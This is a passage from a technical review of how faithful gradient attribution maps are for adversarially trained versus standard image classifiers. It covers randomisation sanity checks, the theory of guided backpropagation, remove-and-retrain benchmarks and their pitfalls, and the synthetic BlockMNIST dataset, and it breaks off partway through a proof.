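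The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training removes such ripples from deep networks. Bhusal and colleagues found that the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less when they added Gaussian noise to the image. But adversarial training did worse when they measured the change in the map relative to the change in the network's output. On this measure, where lower is better, the score for plain gradients rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. The maps could change while the prediction stayed the same and the class scores hardly moved. Adversarial training also makes the class scores more stable, so some of the rise may come from a smaller change in output rather than a larger change in the map. They reduced the problem by blurring an early layer's feature maps during adversarial training, which kept most of the gain in sparsity.

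### A different function to explain

Adversarial training replaces the network, not the attribution method. The old and new networks may agree on most photographs and still compute different functions, because test accuracy does not determine the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, a result that *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses as a starting point.

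Methods that use no attribution map also provide evidence that adversarial training changes the function a network computes. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) finds a small set of pixels in an image that, if left unchanged, guarantees the prediction however the other pixels vary within a set limit. An adversarially trained digit classifier tended to need fewer pixels for this guarantee than an ordinary one. Part of this difference follows directly from robustness, since the guarantee is easier to obtain when small changes have little effect. Still, fewer pixels are decisive for the robust network within that limit.

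If so, the sparse map of the robust network and the scattered map of the standard one may be equally faithful, as with the two linear digit classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues. A hospital that uses a standard classifier would then learn little about that classifier's decisions from the cleaner map of a robust classifier trained on the same scans, because the map could accurately describe how the robust classifier depends on the image while the hospital's classifier depends on it differently.

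## Randomising weights and labels

An attribution map should at least depend on the classifier it describes. The output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, depends only on the picture. It can still pass for an explanation, since the outline of a bird is roughly what people expect a bird classifier to use. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared edge-detector output with popular attribution maps for an ImageNet network and found some of them strikingly similar. They proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether the map changes. The gradient maps of robust networks also trace outlines, so they too may reflect the picture rather than the classifier.

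### The two tests

The weight test starts with a trained network and its map for one image. Adebayo and colleagues replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, recompute the map and compare it with the original. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, this cascading randomisation takes 17 steps. They also run a version that randomises one layer at a time and keeps all the others trained, to measure how much the map depends on that layer.

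In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the training labels so that they have no relation to the images, then train a network until it reproduces more than 95% of them. The network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that gave the same maps for both networks would not be explaining how images relate to their true labels.

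Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the orders, giving 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result can depend on whether one takes absolute values first. The four-pixel maps $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ and $(4, 3, -2, -1)$ have a rank correlation of 1 by absolute value but only 0.2 with the signs kept.

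The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in the two maps:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

Here $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance and $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance of the two patches, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for a pair of maps is the average over all patches. Adebayo and colleagues also correlated the local edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all the measures were close to zero.

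### Which methods responded

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed the same in every network, no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated a child's age from a hand radiograph, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with entirely random weights.

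Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. The outline of the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network once the last layer is random. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the sign counts as part of the map.

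The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit the background is zero, so only the strokes can receive a nonzero score, whatever the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying an image by random vectors instead of a gradient, and the structure of the image dominated the result.

Some edges in gradient maps come from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a rectified linear unit at each position and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge both the pattern and the gradient change. The gradient map therefore shows outlines even when the network is untrained, so outlines are weak evidence that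 training produced them.

### Why guided backpropagation is sharp

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation can do without learned weights. They consider a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ random filters $w_i$ followed by an output layer with random weights $V_{ij}$. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, the score of a class is $\sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\max(0, w_i\cdot y_j)$, and its gradient with respect to the patch is

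$$\sum_{i:\,w_i\cdot y_j>0} V_{ij}\,w_i.$$

The random weights $V_{ij}$ are as often negative as positive, so the terms cancel on average and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops every term with a negative $V_{ij}$. The remaining filters all have positive multipliers and respond to the patch $y_j$. A random filter that responds to $y_j$ is more likely than not to resemble it, and the average of all such filters points in the direction of $y_j$. So each patch of the map approximately copies the corresponding patch of the image. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the whole map approximates the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

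Recovering the image takes more filters as the filter size grows, so it is easy with small filters. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer image than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, which had to reconstruct the whole image at once.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, so patches without edges activate nothing and vanish from the map, and later convolutional layers remove further patches. This leaves a clean drawing of the object with little background, which looks like an explanation of the class even though it changes little with the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images, and guided backpropagation maps changed far less between classes than plain gradient maps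 did, in both trained and random VGG-16 networks. They also altered a picture of a panda with FGSM until a trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

Guided backpropagation depends on some weights. Randomising the top layers of VGG-16 barely changed the map, but randomising only the first convolutional layer made it blurry. Adebayo and colleagues, who tested other networks, found almost no change whichever layer they randomised.

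This is the standard precedent for distrusting a clean map, but it applies only partly to robust networks. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation but not the network, so its map is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. A robust network's gradient map is the derivative of the network's output, so the argument of Nie and colleagues does not apply to it.

### Dependence on the task

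Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures confounds the weight test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. If a random network responds to the digit simply because nothing else is there, its map highlights the digit, and so does the correct map of the trained network, so we can't judge the method from their agreement. Similarly, many ImageNet pictures contain one centred object.

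They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image shows a digit, either alone or with a rectangle or an empty circle added. One copy of the network learns to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another task, two small photographs stand side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always comes from the same group of five classes, which includes espresso. On these tasks, both the guided backpropagation maps and the plain gradient maps of trained networks highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and may be too weak a requirement to separate methods at all.

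The result is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive. A network that has learned to ignore baboons may filter them out early, leaving only the espresso in the filtered image. The photograph experiment computes the map for the true label. A harder test would compute the same network's map for a wrong class and check whether it changes. The VGG-16 results suggest that guided backpropagation would do badly on this test.

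### What the similarity score rewards

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues first took 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the 30 regions each method ranked highest with blurred copies, and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three in the weight test. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output score backwards through the network, showed the same pattern.

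The experiment may favour guided backpropagation, because blurring destroys edges and guided backpropagation marks them. The method may therefore find the regions where blurring does most damage without describing anything specific to the prediction. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that altering images in this way is an imperfect criterion, but their analysis of the weight test does not rely on it.

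Part of the problem is SSIM. If two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of the SSIM formula shrinks to $c_2/(c_2+v_A+v_B)$. With $c_2 = 0.0009$ and a variance of 0.01 in each patch, this is about 0.04. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given patch means and no negative covariance, uncorrelated ones have the lowest expected score. A noisy method thus scores well in the weight test because its maps are uncorrelated with any other map, including each other, so one cannot separate the effect of randomising the network from the noise in the maps.

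Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ keeps its trained weights and $g$ is randomised. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. In a VGG-16 network with random upper layers, the maps still marked the outline of a fish as relevant, but not the surface of a lake or a patch of grass.

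Strongly active features also tend to keep the most influence when the weights above them are randomised. Binder and colleagues calculate how often a group of weakly active units would then outweigh a group of strongly active ones. For two groups of equal size and a tenfold difference in activity, their formula gives about 3%. The effect is even larger in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The class scores of a ResNet-34 still correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomised one of its layers. A map that changed completely would be unfaithful, because the network itself had changed only partly.

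They propose comparing maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, or leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, since it removes the strong features first. They acknowledge that these refinements are hard to define in general and may need adapting to each architecture. They advise using the weight test as a yes-or-no test and never using it to rank two methods that both pass.

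Binder and colleagues agree with Adebayo and colleagues that a change in the weights should change the explanation, so none of this defends a method whose map stays the same after the whole network is randomised.

### Robust networks

Few researchers have run these tests on adversarially trained networks. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, ran them on networks trained with a family of methods that extend the dual-norm argument. These methods penalise the size of the attacker's change instead of capping it, and the choice of penalty determines which norm of the gradient the training keeps small. One version, the elastic net, penalises the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm together. Most of their results come from networks trained with one-step attacks, which for the ℓ1 penalty are exactly FGSM, so these networks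 may be less robust than PGD-trained ones.

They applied cascading randomisation to EfficientNet-B0 networks trained on ImageNette and computed the SSIM between the original gradient map and the map after each step. The similarity fell as more layers were randomised, which supports their conclusion that the trained weights matter for the pattern of the map. Once all the weights were random, the maps looked blank because the pixel scores were uniformly small.

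Gong and colleagues take the blank maps to mean that no part of the image plays a major role in the untrained network's decision, but the maps provide little evidence about adversarial training. A fully reinitialised network retains nothing from its training, so the same architecture should give equally faint maps if it is reinitialised after standard training. How faint a map looks also depends on the display scale. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before showing it, which makes a faint map look as bright as a strong one.

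The label test did not work as designed because the adversarially trained network failed to fit the shuffled labels. It gave the same prediction for every image, so its gradient was zero everywhere. The standard networks of Adebayo and colleagues memorised the shuffled labels, and their maps reflected what they had memorised. A zero gradient is the correct map for a constant output, but this is true of any network, so the result is not evidence about robust networks in particular. A fairer test would use a perturbation budget small enough for the network to fit the random labels.

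Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to a randomisation test. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, with about a tenth of the training images exchanged, and compared the two networks' maps on 500 images. The maps were quite different after standard training and much more similar after adversarial training, both by SSIM and by the overlap of the highest-ranked pixels.

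Maps of robust networks trained from different starting points would also agree if they reflected mostly the image and little of the network, as with guided backpropagation. That is unlikely here, because the maps changed when the weights were randomised. More plausibly, adversarial training leads these networks to learn similar functions. The agreement between their maps does not show that standard maps are less faithful, since two standard networks may rely on different pixels.

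The analysis of Binder and colleagues suggests that comparing how fast the SSIM falls for a robust and a standard network would favour the standard network for the wrong reason. Its maps are noisy, and noise alone pushes SSIM towards zero. Blank areas in sparse maps instead raise SSIM. Where both maps are blank, all means, variances and covariances are zero, so the formula reduces to $(c_1/c_1)(c_2/c_2)$ and the patch scores 1. If half the patches are blank in both maps and the rest score 0.04, the average is 0.52, although the parts of the maps with any content are unrelated. Gong and colleagues attribute the high SSIM of one sparsified method to its sparsity. A robust network could therefore seem less sensitive to its weights only because its map has more empty space.

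### What a pass means

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the tests as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Passing them does not show that a map is faithful, because a "map" that printed the network's first few thousand weights as pixels would also change completely when the weights did. Some users infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, finds low similarity between the maps before and after, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

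The tests can also fail to distinguish robust from standard networks, as linear classifiers show. Replacing a linear classifier's weights with random numbers turns its gradient into white noise, however the classifier was trained. A robust and a standard linear classifier therefore both pass as clearly as possible, even if one has a sparse map and the other a cluttered one.

The evidence from deep networks is similar. The plain gradient passed the randomisation test on the standard networks of Adebayo and colleagues, and it responded to the weights of the robust networks of Gong and colleagues. Because the result is the same for both kinds of network, it cannot show which has the more faithful maps. It does rule out the explanation that robust networks have clean maps because the maps only trace the image's edges and would look the same whatever the network had learned.

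## Removing pixels and retraining

An attribution map can change with a network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to remove the marked pixels and measure the loss in accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this check works only if one also trains a new network on the altered images. Two studies have since applied their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), to robust networks, and both found that robust networks have better maps than standard ones. But ROAR measures something slightly different from faithfulness, and the difference matters more when comparing two networks than when comparing two attribution methods.

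### The procedure

ROAR scores one attribution method on one network in six steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute the map of every training and test image, and rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. In every image, replace the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on the modified training images, starting from random weights.
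5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the modified test images.
6. Repeat for several values of $t$, and again with a random ranking of the pixels.

If the map ranks informative pixels highly, accuracy falls faster than under the random ranking. Keep and retrain (KAR) instead replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good map should preserve accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues ran both versions with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They tested 18 attribution methods at five values of $t$ between 10% and 90%. This required 540 modified datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

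Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it is needed to tell whether accuracy falls because removing pixels destroys information or because the network handles unfamiliar, blanked-out images poorly. On ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each image. The original network's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so only about 13 of the 76 lost points came from missing information.

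They also built a problem with 16 features, of which four are informative about the label, and removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

### Plain gradients of standard networks

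The table gives some of the ImageNet accuracies from Hooker and colleagues. A good map has a high value in the first column of figures and a low value in the second. The Sobel filter is an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of gradients computed on noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy with the top 10% kept | Accuracy with the top 90% removed |
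|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79% | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 53.38% | 10.41% |

The new network was more accurate when the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient were removed than when random pixels were removed, so the gradient found informative pixels no better than chance. The gap was wider on the other datasets. With 90% of pixels removed, accuracy on Food-101 was 78.36% for the gradient ranking and 68.37% for the random ranking, and on Birdsnap it was 56.08% and 38.12%, respectively. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the plain gradient overall.

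The same gradient beats the random ranking when one keeps its top pixels. The two results are compatible because the ranking used the sign of the gradient, which puts the most negative values in the bottom 10%. The output is as sensitive to those pixels as to the ones with large positive values, so the informative pixels are at both ends of the ranking and not in the middle. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradient, which ranks pixels by the gradient's magnitude alone, it did slightly better than random in ROAR. So the plain gradient of a standard network is a weak guide, but some of its poor performance comes from how they ranked the pixels.

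### Robust networks on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues applied ROAR and KAR to copies of a small convolutional network that differed in training. They trained one copy normally, and it reached 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained the others against PGD attacks of increasing strength, for example with ℓ2 budgets that rose to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. The map was either the gradient of the loss or gradient × input. For each network and map, they replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels with a constant, trained three new networks per fraction and averaged the test accuracies.

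This gives a curve of accuracy against the fraction replaced. The ROAR score is the area over the curve minus the same area for a random ranking. The KAR score is the area under the curve minus the random ranking's area. To take invented accuracies, suppose that after removal at the five fractions a random ranking leaves 72%, 70%, 67%, 62% and 54%, while a map leaves 70%, 66%, 60%, 52% and 40%. The gaps are 2, 4, 7, 10 and 14 points. By the trapezoid rule the area between the curves is

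$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{2} + 4 + 7 + 10 + \tfrac{14}{2}\right) = 5.8 \text{ points},$$

so the ROAR score is 0.058.

Both scores correlated strongly and positively with the budget ε used in training, except for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks under KAR. Gradient × input scored higher than the plain gradient. Kim and colleagues expected this because gradient × input estimates the effect of removing a pixel altogether.

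The scores also fell almost steadily as accuracy on unmodified test images rose, with the same exception. Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes gradients reflect a network's internal workings better but lowers its accuracy.

Under ROAR, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost less score for a given accuracy than those trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Under KAR, the reverse was true. Kim and colleagues infer that ℓ2 training helps the gradient identify important pixels and ℓ∞ training helps it identify unimportant ones.

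Retraining has an advantage for comparing robust and standard classifiers because the original network's confidence and accuracy do not directly affect the score. The original network influences the new one only through the attribution ranking, which determines which pixels are removed from the images.

### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wanted to test a specific assumption: pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. ROAR alone does not test it, since it looks at one end of the ranking. They therefore defined

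$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k).$$

The first term is the accuracy of a new network trained and tested on images in which all but the top-ranked $k$ per cent of values are set to zero. The second term is the same for the bottom-ranked $k$ per cent. A random ranking gives zero on average. In an invented example, new networks reach 48% accuracy with a standard network's top 10% and 56% with its bottom 10%, so DiffROAR is −8 points and the pixels with small gradients are more useful. For a robust network in the same example, the accuracies are 60% and 45%, so DiffROAR is +15 points.

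Applying the same subtraction at $k = 10\%$ to Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet accuracies for standard networks gives 0.9 points for the signed gradient, −0.2 for the edge filter and 52 for SmoothGrad-Squared.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixel values by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score, treating each colour channel of a pixel as a separate value. They varied $k$ from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs for each setting. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes.

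| Dataset and network | DiffROAR, standard training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Positive at every $k$ below 100% | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10\%$ |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | No better than random at most $k$ | Positive at every $k$ below 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative below about 40% | Positive |

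On all four datasets, DiffROAR increased with ε for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The standard ResNets' negative scores are surprising. A map made of noise would score zero, so these models' gradients systematically ranked the more predictive values lower.

The effect is not limited to one architecture. At $k = 20\%$, the standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception V3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while the versions trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 scored about 15. The pattern held after changes to the learning rate, momentum and weight decay in retraining, and also when using the gradient of the loss. Skipping the retraining gave similar results for the ResNets but not for the fully connected networks, where the standard maps also scored above zero. The appendix is inconsistent about signed gradients. According to its introduction, they fail for both kinds of network, but the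 detailed results show positive scores for the robust ones.

Shah and colleagues report a much larger gap than Kim and colleagues did, across more datasets and architectures. They also reject Kim and colleagues' boundary-tilting explanation, citing a proof that the pattern in its two-dimensional example does not carry over to more dimensions.

Both studies used fully connected or convolutional networks. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) discusses ROAR and removes patches from images shown to a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It studies how networks react to missing patches, so it provides no evidence about the maps of robust networks. Bhusal and colleagues (2026) compared robust and standard networks and found that adversarial training typically raised the score on ROAD, a test that skips the retraining.

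### A new network in place of the old one

Both studies use the pixels that are useful to a new network to infer which pixels the original network depends on. This assumes that a network trained on masked images learns the same features as the network that produced the map, which Shah and colleagues call the method's major limitation. They defend the assumption with findings that networks of the same architecture learn similar features in separate training runs.

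The defence is reasonable for a standard network's map, since the new network is trained in much the same way as the original, but it is weaker for a robust network's map. Neither study mentions adversarial training at the retraining step, and DiffROAR is defined using the best accuracy on the masked images, not the best accuracy under attack. Robust and standard networks probably rely on different features, so a network retrained in the standard way is a poor substitute for a robust one.

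This difference alone can produce the pattern that Shah and colleagues found. The constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues has one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones with mean 0.03. A standard classifier could add up the weak features and ignore the strong one, while a robust classifier could use only the strong one. Both would be linear, so both gradient maps would be exact. We can then train new classifiers on the top 100 or bottom 100 features of each ranking, breaking ties at random. A classifier with 100 weak features is right about 62% of the time, because their sum has mean 3 and standard deviation 10.

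| Map explains | Accuracy on top 100 | Accuracy on bottom 100 | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 62% | 95% | −33 points |
| Robust classifier | 95% | 62% | +33 points |

The standard map scores badly because it correctly highlights the features the network depends on, which are useless in small numbers. The example is extreme, since ordinary training would also give the strong feature some weight. But a perfectly faithful map can still get a negative score and can score lower than the robust network's map.

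### Redundant features

Suppose two pixels, $p$ and $q$, both always equal the label, and a network uses only $p$. A map that marks only $p$ is exactly right. But when ROAR removes $p$ and retrains, the new network learns to use $q$ and accuracy stays at 100%, so the map scores no higher than one that marks an irrelevant pixel.

This kind of redundancy is normal in photographs. A network trained on a random tenth of each ImageNet picture keeps most of its accuracy, so the same information must be present in many places. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that measuring accuracy at several removal fractions should reveal a sharp drop when the last redundant copy disappears. This works when a ranking places all the copies near the top, but not for $p$ and $q$, because a faithful map need not rank $q$ above any other unused pixel.

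Shah and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. All features are then equally informative, so no ranking of them can score better than another.

ROAR can also fail to penalize a map for ranking the important pixels in the wrong order. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) consider two images that a classifier has to tell apart and that differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One map scores the pixels $(1, 2, 0)$, in proportion to the differences, and another scores them $(2, 1, 0)$. The first map is better, but the two tie under ROAR because accuracy falls only when both of the first two pixels are removed. In a rotated coordinate system, the whole difference between the images would lie along one axis, so removing one coordinate would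 be enough to lower accuracy. ROAR scores therefore depend on the coordinate system used to represent the image.

Park and colleagues propose shifting each image in the direction opposite to its attribution map instead of blanking pixels, then using a diffusion model to turn the result back into a natural-looking image before retraining. They compare attribution methods with one another, so their results don't show how robust and standard networks would compare.

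### Information in the shape of the mask

Blanking out pixels also adds a pattern of blanks to the image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. A network retrained on the blanked images can then classify them by the position of the blank, so accuracy does not drop and the good map gets a bad score.

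They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image, and let $I$ denote mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The accuracy that retraining can reach depends on the left side. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what we want to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second, but it is zero when the mask can be recovered from the masked image, as it can when all removed pixels are set to the same value.

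The mask alone can reveal a lot about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values, and with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the same architecture on full images. They also ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the pixels each method scored highest and by keeping only those pixels. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. When they hid the mask by filling each gap with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, the correlation rose to 0.61.

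Shah and colleagues argue that the fill value cannot matter, because they apply the same replacement to every image of every class. When they filled the gaps in CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise instead of zeros, their results did not change. This addresses the worry about the fill value but probably not the one about the mask, because pixels of pure noise still stand out from their surroundings and a network could therefore learn where the gaps are.

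The leak favours clean maps in some tests but not in others. In ROAR it keeps accuracy up, which lowers a map's score. If robust networks' maps follow the object, their masks should reveal the class more readily than scattered masks do, and the rise in ROAR scores that Kim and colleagues found would have happened despite the leak. In KAR, and in the first term of DiffROAR, the leak raises the score, for example when a horse-shaped mask reveals that the image shows a horse.

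### High scores without a network

The shape of a mask affects the score in a second way, even if the shape reveals nothing about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing pixels at random from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removes scattered pixels, the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area, and neither uses a network.

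| Share removed | New network's accuracy, scattered pixels | New network's accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can largely fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a large hole removes whole parts of the bird. ROAR therefore gives the rectangle a far better score, even though the rectangle contains no information about any model.

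Blurring a map has a similar effect, since it turns scattered marks into patches. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several attribution methods on three datasets, using neither the image nor the network, so the blurring could not add information about the network. Gaussian blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum did so in 74.

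They also prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label equals the first. The original map ranks the first pixel higher for one version of the model and the second pixel higher for another. If it is replaced by a constant map that ranks the first pixel higher for every model, ROAR always removes the pixel that carries the label, so accuracy drops to chance and the score is as good as it can be.

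Junghoon Seo co-wrote this critique, the geometric one and the CIFAR-10 study by Kim and colleagues. The smooth maps of ℓ2-trained networks produce coherent holes, so these networks should do well in ROAR even if their maps are no more faithful than scattered ones. Their best results in the CIFAR-10 study were indeed under ROAR. Kim and colleagues subtract the result for a random ranking, but this does not correct for the effect of coherent holes, because a random ranking removes scattered pixels. A better baseline would be as patchy as the robust network's map, such as the same network's map of a different image.

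The shape effect also helps explain why SmoothGrad-Squared scores 52 points on a standard ResNet-50. The tenth of the pixels it ranks highest is no more useful to a new network than a random tenth (63.25% and 63.60%). The large difference comes from the bottom tenth, which is almost useless, perhaps because it consists of connected stretches of background. A standard network can therefore have a very high DiffROAR with a different attribution method, and the plain gradient's low score may come from its local noise as much as from the network.

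An object outline drawn without a model might therefore score well if it is filled in. Thin edges are not enough, as the edge filter's results show, but keeping a filled silhouette preserves the object, and removing it leaves a large hole. The silhouette's shape can also reveal the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) warns that masks based on a segmentation of the image can leak class information in this way, and instead uses masks that do not depend on the image's content.

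If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a new network may still find the boat pixels more useful. A map that wrongly marks the boat would then score higher than one that correctly marks the water. The test can thus favour plausible maps over faithful ones, even though no person has marked which pixels matter.

Shah and colleagues accept that retraining cannot give a conclusive answer unless one knows which features the original network learned. They therefore repeated the comparison on artificial images in which they chose where to put the information about the class.

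## Images whose informative pixels are known in advance

Researchers who build their own images can decide which pixels carry information about the class. A network that classifies such images almost perfectly must be using those pixels, so researchers can compare its attribution map with them. Shah and colleagues built one such dataset, BlockMNIST, to check their finding, from retraining experiments, that the gradients of robust networks rank pixels better than those of standard networks.

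### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. The signal block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block always holds a square with two diagonals. The signal block is equally likely to be on top or at the bottom. The design imitates photographs, where an object can appear in different places and shares simple patterns such as edges with the rest of the picture.

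Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks and ResNet-18 networks, both in the ordinary way and against ℓ2 attacks. Both the standard and the robust networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, which has to come from the digit because the null block has no information about the label. When they set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. The equal accuracy makes the comparison cleaner than one on photographs, where robust networks are usually less accurate.

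The standard networks' gradients marked both the digit and the square, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues also measured the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the null block and found that it was much larger for standard networks. The pattern was the same when the digits were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten.

They also considered whether noise left over from the random starting weights makes standard gradients poor. This is unlikely, because on the four ordinary image datasets of the retraining study, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

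### Feature leakage

In a control experiment, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the top block. The standard networks' gradients then marked the digit and left the null block blank, so something about the digit's varying position causes the marks on the null block in BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that a standard network's gradient marks both where the informative feature sits in the given image and where it sits in other images, which they call feature leakage.

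The BlockMNIST-Top networks learned to ignore the bottom half of the image. Their accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, on images with the digit at the bottom, so a blank gradient in the bottom half was correct.

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified problem. Each input consists of $d$ blocks and has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains $y\,u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains noise of length at most $\eta < 1/(10d)$, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise.

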